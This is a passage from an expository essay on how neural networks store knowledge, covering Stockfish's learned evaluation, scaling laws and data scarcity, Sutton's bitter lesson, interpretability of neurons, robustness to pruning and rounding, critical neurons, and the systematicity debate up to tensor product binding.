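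The second comparison comes from Stockfish, a free chess program. It searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Until 2020 it calculated the scores with a formula that experts wrote using chess concepts and tuned over many test games. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative to the formula. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network takes basic inputs and was trained on the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. Both versions could use the same search.

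The learned evaluation eventually became about 250 Elo points stronger than the hand-written formula, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81% against it. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, dropped the formula altogether.

But the formula helped train the network that replaced it. The first training scores came from Stockfish's own search, which used the formula to judge positions several moves ahead. Looking ahead made the scores more accurate, and the network learned to predict them without searching. Human chess concepts have since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 (2026) added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Experts still choose to give the network information about threats, but training determines how much a threat to a knight matters.

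### Scaling laws and the supply of text

For language models, researchers describe the gains from data with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as either one grows, and advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022. Their formula was:

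L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because no one can fully predict what a writer will put next.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher. Roughly the same computation could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

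The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the text removes only 18% of the part of the loss that depends on data, and halving that part takes about twelve times as much text. The exact constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got an exponent of 0.37 for data. The smaller model still comes out ahead in their version, but by less than half as much.

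Developers have moved away from the 2022 recipe, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A small model takes less compute to run, so it can be worth training on far more text than the recipe recommends. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight. The smallest of Meta's original Llama 3 models, from 2024, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens.

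At this rate, text is becoming scarce. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Repeating text stretches the supply a little, since Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as new text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues ran experiments that assumed scarce text and unlimited computation. They estimated that restraining the weights more strongly and averaging the predictions of several models could match their standard recipe with about a fifth of the text. Scaling laws therefore depend on the training method.

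Developers also train on synthetic data, which models or other programs generate. In 2001, Banko and Brill tried something similar. They trained ten classifiers on a million words, used them to label new text, and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they kept every label instead, it fell to 76%. With correct labels, accuracy had kept rising up to a billion words. Synthetic data is safer when something other than the model can check it, as Lean can check a proof.

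Scaling laws predict a model's average loss on text like its training text, but not its performance in unfamiliar conditions, which must be tested separately.

### Sutton's doubts

Sutton does not see language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, though many people do. In an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that the models exploit massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He thinks they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they were right. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is eventually surpassed.

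Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a starting point for learning by trial and error, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation than to learning about the physical world, whose behaviour has to be discovered.

By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that learning from the internet allowed enormous scaling, but that the internet is finite and the world is far larger. Javed, his former student, argues that synthetic data does not remove the limit, because people still have to decide which data are good. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*,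 Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

Results in board games support Sutton. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, won 89 of 100 games against an earlier version first trained on human games. But a computer can simulate Go exactly and with little computation, which is not true of medicine or conversation. Patel's reply has held up well in mathematics, where language models have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Outside such fields Sutton's prediction remains unresolved, since no system that learned only from its own experience has anything like a language model's breadth.

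### What a child needs

A child learns to talk from far fewer words than language models are typically trained on. Griffiths and colleagues compare the trillions of words used in pretraining with an estimated 10 million to 100 million for a human learner, and note that models trained on so little have much less impressive linguistic abilities. As a rough estimate from Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss that depends on data would be about 2.4 at 100 million tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, although 100 million is well below the range the formula was meant for.

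Griffiths and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one explanation of its examples over another. Suppose two learners are told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid. One might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is also valid because it assumes the numbers count upwards. The other might guess "3, 4 → 3" because it prefers strings that share characters with the example. Both guesses fit the example. Babies seem to start with useful biases, such as a tendency to track objects and look for causes. A network with random weights lacks these biases, so it needs more data.

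Defenders of large data can answer that a baby is not a blank slate, since evolution supplied those biases. On this view, pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison is between how a pretrained model and a person learn something new. A pretrained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Children also have richer input, since they see, touch and move things while they learn words. But richer input alone has not been enough for networks to match children, since networks trained on first-person video have not yet developed strong symbolic abilities.

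The objection shows that present training methods are wasteful, but it gives little support to hand-written knowledge, because nobody has written a program that talks like a child. Networks can also learn some things from about as much language as a child hears. Huebner and Willits's networks learned grammatical and semantic categories from only five million words. In practice, then, built-in assumptions are more useful where examples are scarce.

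Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. The transformers did worse than the convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million.

### Where the human design went

The assumption at issue in that experiment is that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. A convolutional network therefore uses the same weights at every position. A detector for patches of 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, separate detectors for all 38,416 positions would need 960,400 weights, and each detector would have to learn only from what appeared at its own position.

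Within days of the essay's publication, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cited convolution as evidence against Sutton's argument. *A Better Lesson* argues that people still build in knowledge, but now do so through the design of networks, the choice of training procedure, and the collection and labelling of data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to claim that a network will learn how lighting changes colours once someone has assembled the right images, because this only shifts the human work to assembling them. He thought that any comparison should count all the resources used, including human ingenuity and electricity.

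The data contain even more human work. Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks learned their most symbol-like abilities from material produced by symbolic systems, including language, mathematics and computer code. Developers also choose which pages to keep, and may then train the model to give answers that people prefer or that a checking program accepts. So the success of language models does not show that symbols are unnecessary. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbolic systems may describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while networks describe how they solve them.

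Sutton can accept much of this. His essay allows for convolution, and in 2026 he said that he wants sophisticated algorithms as long as they scale with computation. He distinguishes between designing a way to learn and supplying the knowledge to be learned. Convolution had to be designed only once to apply to every image, whereas MYCIN needed a new rule for each kind of case. The distinction is less clear for Stockfish's threat inputs, which are chess knowledge but apply to every position.

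People still shape "bottom-up" knowledge by deciding what a network receives, how its units connect and what counts as an error. It is bottom-up because nobody states the particular conclusions or how much each piece of evidence should count. Someone can correct the flight rules by adding another name to line 2, but correcting a network usually means supplying more examples or changing the training, without being sure what else will change.

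By this definition, some learned systems are more bottom-up than others. AlphaGo Zero received the rules of Go and produced its own examples. The ImageNet winner learned from photographs, but people had chosen the 1,000 categories and labelled the pictures. A language model learns from descriptions, in which people have already sorted things into named categories and chosen what to record. It can find connections among those descriptions that no writer noticed, but if nobody has recorded whether a particular bird can fly, it has to infer the answer from descriptions of other birds.

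## Is learned knowledge spread over many units, and does that protect it from damage?

A network stores what it learns in its weights. If training spreads each item over many weights and units, as defenders of distributed representations argued, losing a few should do little harm. Hinton and colleagues tested this in 1986 by damaging a small trained network.

### Damaging a 20-word network

The network received three-letter words and had to produce their meanings. It had 30 letter units (ten for each position in the word) and 30 meaning units, each representing one feature of meaning. Word meanings were random, with each feature having a 20% chance of being active. Signals from letters to meanings passed through 20 middle units, each connected to all the letter units and all the meaning units. The meaning units also affected one another, which helped turn a nearly correct set of features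 into a familiar one. After long training on 20 words, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

Training gave each of the network's 20 middle units a part in many of the 20 words, although there were enough units to use one per word. Removing a unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words. With one middle unit missing, it made only 140 errors in 10,000 tests. A network with one unit per word would have made 500, if all the words came up equally often, because it would have failed every time on the word whose unit was removed.

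In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. The damaged middle layer sent the meaning units a slightly wrong signal, and they settled into the pattern for that other word. Hinton and colleagues compared this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with brain damage may read PEACH aloud as "apricot". The similarity made the network more interesting as a model of the mind, but such errors would be a drawback in a working system because they look like normal answers. A network with one unit per word would make more errors, but they would be obvious because it would produce no meaning for a lost word.

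In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to every connection of the middle units. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, starting slightly lower this time because the network had less time to settle on an answer. Retraining then raised accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network also got much better at those words. This was more surprising because the meanings were random, so practice on one word gave no information about another.

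A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose "cat" activates middle units 1 and 2, "dog" activates units 2 and 3, and noise has raised the weights from units 1, 2 and 3 to some feature by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Each word's total input to that feature is then 0.4 too high. Retraining on "cat" alone lowers the weights from units 1 and 2 by 0.2 each. This removes the error for "cat" and halves the error for "dog", because both words use unit 2.

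Other noise values could make "dog" worse. But if the noise in each weight is independent and equally large on average, retraining on "cat" reduces the average squared error for "dog" by a quarter. Noise in a shared weight pushes both words off in the same direction, so correcting one helps correct the other. The original training gives no such benefit, because the corrections that two random meanings need are unrelated. Retraining on one word cannot restore another this way if they share no weights, so Hinton and colleagues saw the recovery of unpractised words as a signature of distributed representations.

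### Are the units of large models mixed?

Language models are far larger than this network and have a different structure. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of hidden units that researchers usually call neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the common view that many neurons respond to several quite different things.

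The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns. Suppose two units have to represent three unrelated concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Copper | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pattern and adds up the products. If only "canary" is present, the result is 1 for "canary" and −0.5 for each of the others, so a layer that ignores negative results detects only "canary". If "canary" and "Tuesday" are both present, each scores 0.5 and "copper" scores −1, so the layer still detects the right concepts, but more weakly. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and every score is 0. Superposition therefore works when few concepts occur together,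 much as the scheme for word meanings depended on sparse features.

Packing concepts this tightly doesn't protect them. If unit 2 fails, "Tuesday" and "copper" have the same remaining activation, −0.5, so the network can't tell them apart. Both concepts were spread over two units, but the network had no spare units to make up for the loss. Spreading knowledge over many units therefore protects it from damage only if there is also redundancy.

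*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of one image network had seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. After improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

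Cammarata also trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of units caused superposition, they should have combined unrelated concepts instead. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arose because a neuron began detecting related patterns during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

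These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. More broadly, researchers risk reading meaning into a network that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many standard methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

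Switching neurons off gives more direct evidence than describing what activates them, although Méloux and colleagues extend their warning to these experiments. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used such tests at Anthropic and also examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model seemed to respond to unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but in both cases it helped produce the word "John".

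Even when neurons are clean, facts are still spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable. If these results hold up, large models represent many concepts fairly locally but spread each fact over many neurons, much as the flying network represented features locally and spread each animal over many units.

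Individual predictions also depend on a great many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. The neurons left active differed from token to token, so this does not mean that 92% of the model could be deleted.

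inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. A narrower task may depend on fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they could describe the working parts of a model as economically with its own neurons as with features that a second network had learned in order to untangle them.

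### Removing parts and rounding weights

Large models can lose many of their parts and still perform well. In 2019 Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig removed about 20% of the attention heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, an early language model, without a noticeable loss of performance. Shwai He and colleagues later removed half of the attention layers from Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, and its performance fell by only 2.4%.

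Both groups picked the parts that seemed to matter least, so their results show that the models had some spare parts, but not that most parts are spare. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, came closer to testing accidental damage by deleting more and more neurons from image networks. Networks that classified new images well withstood more deletions than networks that had only memorised their training images. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those that responded to cats, were no more important than neurons that were hard to interpret.

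A network that has memorised its examples relies on many separate details, and deleting a unit may destroy some of them. General patterns apply to many examples, so training has more chances to store them in several places. Large data may therefore help protect a network by forcing it to generalise, although Morcos and Barrett's experiments did not isolate the effect of data size.

Rounding the weights damages all of them slightly. Developers often store a weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values, whereas four bits allow only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Some weights go up and others go down, so many errors cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs. For the same reason, Hinton and colleagues expected many small weight changes to cause little interference.

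Researchers usually measure the effect of rounding a model's weights with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In 2022 Elias Frantar and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta with 175 billion weights. Rounding each weight to the nearest of 16 values (four bits) raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, and using only eight values (three bits) raised it above 7,000. Their own method adjusts the weights not yet rounded to make up for each rounding error, and it kept perplexity to 8.37 with four bits and 8.68 with three.

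The same model worked well after simple rounding to four bits but collapsed at three. More of its knowledge could survive in three bits if the rounding errors were arranged to offset one another. One unusually large weight can make simple rounding much worse. If the 16 values have to run from −8 to 7 to include it, they are 1 apart, and the weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.

Developers use this tolerance mainly to make models smaller and cheaper to run. They need it less for surviving damage, because they can replace a corrupted file with an exact copy, just as they could with a file of written rules. Graceful degradation is a bigger advantage for a brain, which has no backup, than for a program.

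### A few parts that models cannot lose

Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-7B, a model with nearly seven billion weights, depends heavily on one of them. Setting that weight to zero left the model unable to write sensible text and reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice tests to about the level of guessing. Yu and colleagues called such weights super weights. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights together lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

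Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for similar weak points among neurons in 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They used "neuron" broadly, for individual values computed in various parts of a model. For each model, they looked for the smallest group whose removal would multiply perplexity at least tenfold on a short test passage. They then measured the damage on larger collections of text. Some of the results on Wikipedia articles were:

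| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, though the abstract attributes this rise to a 72-billion-weight model. In the 72-billion-weight model, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, or just over three orders of magnitude, which is still enough to make a model useless. The damage to Qwen2.5-32B was much milder, even though it involved 45 neurons.

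Larger models were not consistently more robust to damage. In the Qwen2.5 family, the critical group had three neurons in the smallest model, 45 in the second largest and three again in the largest. The groups stayed the same when Qin and colleagues changed the language or subject of the test passage, and after further training. More data and more weights evidently do not guarantee that a network will spread its most important functions over many neurons.

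Removing the critical neurons one at a time had little effect. Llama-3.2-1B, which has four of them, had a perplexity of 17.9 with all four intact. In a test of every combination, removing any one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The four neurons evidently back one another up, so any one of them is enough to keep the model working. Testing them only separately would wrongly suggest that the model needs none of them.

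A similar pattern appeared in a 70-billion-weight model asked for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron removed, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. The size of the last drop would have been hard to predict from the earlier, more gradual decline.

Most of the critical neurons were in the final step of a block, which compresses the activity of the block's many hidden units before adding it to the running list. Removing neurons from the earlier steps usually did less harm. For example, removing the top 100 there raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity from 17.9 to 78, and removing the top 1,000 raised it to 307. The weak points seem to lie mainly where many signals share a smaller set of units, rather than in the hidden units whose individual roles Cammarata described.

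After losing their critical neurons, three models of about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven tests that Qin and colleagues gave them, including tests of science, programming and instruction-following. Random guessing should score about 25% on one of these, a multiple-choice science test, so a score of zero suggests that the models no longer produced usable answers. It doesn't show whether they had lost their knowledge of science or only the ability to express it.

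### Do damaged models resemble patients?

Removing critical neurons usually turns a model's output into repetitive noise. People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, have more specific difficulties. Speech is halting and ungrammatical in Broca's aphasia, and fluent but makes little sense in Wernicke's. If removing particular parts of a model caused one of these problems without the other, this might show that the model keeps grammar and meaning in separate places.

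*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested this by disabling attention heads. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, types of aphasia and machine-made nonsense, using transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal made a model's answer look aphasic. They ran the search in 42 settings, combining seven models, two speaking tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). It succeeded in 38, and in the other four the models produced machine-made nonsense. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

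In one case, the researchers disabled 101 attention heads in Llama-2-13B, about 6% of the total. The model still answered yes when asked whether it knew Cinderella, but its attempt to tell the story included "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The model seems to have lost grammar but kept its knowledge of the story, though the yes is weak evidence of that knowledge because answering yes requires much less than telling the story.

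The targeted type of aphasia hardly carried over to new prompts. When the damaged models did the other speaking task or answered prompts from a separate aphasia test, their answers matched the intended type in only 1 of 184 scored cases. Their language was still worse overall, and they typically answered 4 of 15 short questions correctly, down from 8.5 before the damage. The heads removed for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also overlapped about three times as much as expected by chance. These findings are evidence against separate, removable modules for grammar and meaning, at least at the level of attention heads.

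Researchers disagree about how closely damaged models resemble patients. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues reproduced the errors of individual patients in a picture-naming task by damaging different layers. Damage to early layers stopped the model from responding, damage to middle layers produced words with related meanings, and damage to late layers produced invented words. Roll and colleagues gave damaged models a written aphasia test and concluded that the overall pattern of errors did not resemble human aphasia, and that models and brains organise language differently.

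The two conclusions can both be right, because the experiments test different things. A search through many possible lesions may well find one that matches a given patient, just as a search guided by a classifier finds answers that satisfy the classifier. To show that a model is organised like a brain, researchers would need to show that damage chosen for reasons other than matching a patient tends to produce human patterns of error, and that those patterns persist across tasks. The failure to carry over to new prompts is evidence against this. The October study is similarly cautious, and uses the types of aphasia to describe how models fail without assuming that the models' parts correspond to brain regions.

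### Redundant knowledge and shared bottlenecks

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider how the damaged parts were chosen. Developers who compress a model look for the parts whose removal does the least harm, whereas Qin and colleagues looked for those whose removal does the most. Accidental damage doesn't select parts by their importance. When Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons at random from three models of about 70 billion weights, perplexity rose gradually.

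Probability explains much of the difference. By Qin and colleagues' count, Llama-3.2-1B has about 62 million neurons, and collapse requires the loss of four particular ones. The chance that 1,000 random removals include all four is less than one in 10¹⁹. If 1% of all the neurons were removed at random, the chance would still be only about one in 100 million, although that much damage would probably cause other problems. The 1986 network held up well under random damage for the same general reason, and nobody searched it for the combination of units whose loss would do the most harm.

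A model also seems to store content differently from how it passes it on. Facts are spread over many neurons, and a model may have several ways to reach the same fact. Even deliberate attempts to remove knowledge often fail. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them. But all of a model's answers depend on some shared components, and if those fail, every fact can become inaccessible at once.

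The flying network has a part like this. Its constant of −2.2 contains no information about any particular animal, but without it the network would wrongly classify both the ostrich and the Adélie penguin as able to fly. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found something comparable in Llama-2-7B in 2024. Setting a few very large activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, but fixing them at their average values, so that they no longer varied with the text, left its perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged at 5.47. The model depended on these activations being large, but did not use them to store information about the text.

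Researchers could try the same substitution on the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues identified. If average values restored normal performance, the neurons would be shared machinery of this kind. If performance stayed poor, they would have to carry information that varies between texts, which would weaken the case for separating content from bottlenecks.

The recovery of unpractised words in 1986 suggests a second test. Researchers could permanently remove a model's critical neurons and briefly retrain the rest on ordinary text that omits a chosen set of facts. If the model could then recall those facts, they must have survived in the remaining weights. If it recovered its grammar but not the facts, the critical neurons would have held part of the knowledge itself.

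A third test would change the training. Qin and colleagues suggest designing models that spread critical functions more evenly. Dropout, an established technique, switches off random units during training so that a network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. But it rarely switches off a particular group of four neurons together, so it might not protect against losing the most damaging combinations. Switching off chosen groups during training would address this more directly. Comparing the two methods would show whether sudden collapse is an avoidable result of current training or an inherent result of passing so many signals through the same bottlenecks.

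## Can learned patterns handle structure and new combinations?

A network may store its knowledge robustly enough to survive damage and still fail to apply it to new combinations of familiar words. For example, it may learn from "cats chase dogs" but fail on "dogs chase cats". People rarely fail this way. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from this that the mind cannot be a network at the level of thought.

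### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the word systematicity for the property that a system able to handle one combination of parts can also handle the same parts rearranged. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller with a phrase book is different, and could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without any idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker knows a language like that. The argument runs as follows:

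1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this. They build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule, so a system that can form one can form the other.
3. Networks of linked units don't explain it. If one unit stands for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", learning to use the first has no bearing on the second.
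4. Engineers could wire a network to build and process structured expressions, but it would then be only the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

This argument implies that a theory of thought has to be symbolic, and that networks can at most explain how the brain implements the symbols. Giving John two units, one for John as the lover and one for John as the loved, wouldn't help because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out, the two units would have no more in common with each other than either would have with a unit for "has a handle".

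They also answered the claim that networks are robust. They thought that tolerance of damage comes from the hardware, so a symbol system running on a network would have it too. They also disagreed that rules must fail abruptly, since a program can apply a rule to a degree that depends on how closely its conditions are met, much as MYCIN did.

The second premise is weaker than it seems, because symbols make systematicity easy to build but do not guarantee it. A programmer can write a rule for "John loves the girl" and forget to write one for "the girl loves John". MYCIN was entirely symbolic, yet it could not compare two patients. The fourth premise also limits the conclusion. If some networks can run symbol systems, then networks can be systematic, and the remaining question is how an ordinary network might learn to be.

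### The past tense of English verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the past tense seemed to show that a network could behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. The English past tense is a good test because most verbs add "-ed", many common ones are irregular, and speakers can form the past tense of a verb they have just heard for the first time. The model had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, connected by adjustable weights with no hidden layer.

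Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, most of them regular, and trained it on the whole set for 190 more passes. At first the model handled the irregular verbs well, then it began to add regular endings to them, as children do when they say "bringed" or "hitted", and finally it got both kinds right.

Rumelhart and McClelland explained this course of learning with a miniature network of eight input and eight output units. Every input turned on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either unit 7 or unit 8. The rule was to keep the first two and swap the last, so that 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stayed the same. After 20 rounds of training on the exception and a single regular case, the network set each output unit correctly close to 90% of the time. They then trained it on all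 18 possible inputs. Within ten rounds it had learned the rule and was applying it to the exception too. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right. Once the regular cases produced almost no error, most of the remaining error came from the exception, and the weights changed to accommodate it.

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children need not discover any rules of the past tense, or even that there are rules. In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince praised the model's precision but argued, among other criticisms, that it failed at its own task. It got about a third of 72 regular verbs outside its training wrong, producing "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Nobody says "membled", but a child or program that overuses the rule "add -ed" will produce "bringed", which is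 wrong but easy to understand.

The model also could not distinguish some words. It described each word as an unordered set of overlapping triples of sounds. Using letters in place of sounds, and # for the edge of a word, "banana" consists of #ba, ban, ana, nan and na#. The made-up word "bananana" consists of the same five triples, so the network would represent both words identically. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". A model whose only input is sound has to treat them alike, just as the flying network had to treat the puffin and the penguin alike.

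Pinker and Prince also objected that the model could learn rules found in no human language, such as reversing the order of the sounds in every word. They rejected the model as an explanation of why children make errors like "bringed". The model started making such errors when its vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420 and regular verbs became the majority. Children's vocabularies do not jump like that, and children add the regular ending to irregular verbs at a low and fairly steady rate, about 2.5% of the time.

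Most of these faults were specific to one small model. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network, which read a verb's sounds in order and had hidden layers. It gave the right past tense for about 99% of regular verbs it had not seen. It usually failed on unseen irregular verbs, but a person who had never heard "went" would also get the past tense of "go" wrong. So, contrary to the earlier criticism, networks can extend the regular pattern to new verbs.

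The evidence about people fits the simple rule less well. A rule that adds "-ed" to any verb stem should apply regardless of how the verb sounds or what it means, and on the usual account a learner should acquire it suddenly. McClelland and Patterson compared these predictions with what researchers had observed, and reported that learning is gradual and that people's use of the regular ending does depend on sound and meaning, as network models predict. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won the debate, although the model's central ideas had spread through the study of language. The rule describes what nearly all speakers do with nearly all new verbs, but the network models account better for the small departures from it.

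### Binding words to roles

The model had trouble with "banana" because it had no good way to record which sound went where. Smolensky thought the same problem lay behind Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise. He agreed with them that thoughts have parts, but denied that a network needs a separate unit for each part or each combination. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) develops the alternative, in research that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism.

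His method describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Every filler and every role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors is the list of all the products of a number from one and a number from the other. Multiplying a filler by its role in this way binds them together, and adding up the results gives one vector for the whole structure:

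whole = (filler₁ ⊗ role₁) + (filler₂ ⊗ role₂) + …

Suppose cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). The verb has the same role in both sentences, so it can be left out.

| Sentence | Subject binding | Object binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | cats ⊗ subject = (1, 1, 2, 2) | dogs ⊗ object = (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | dogs ⊗ subject = (3, 3, 1, 1) | cats ⊗ object = (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

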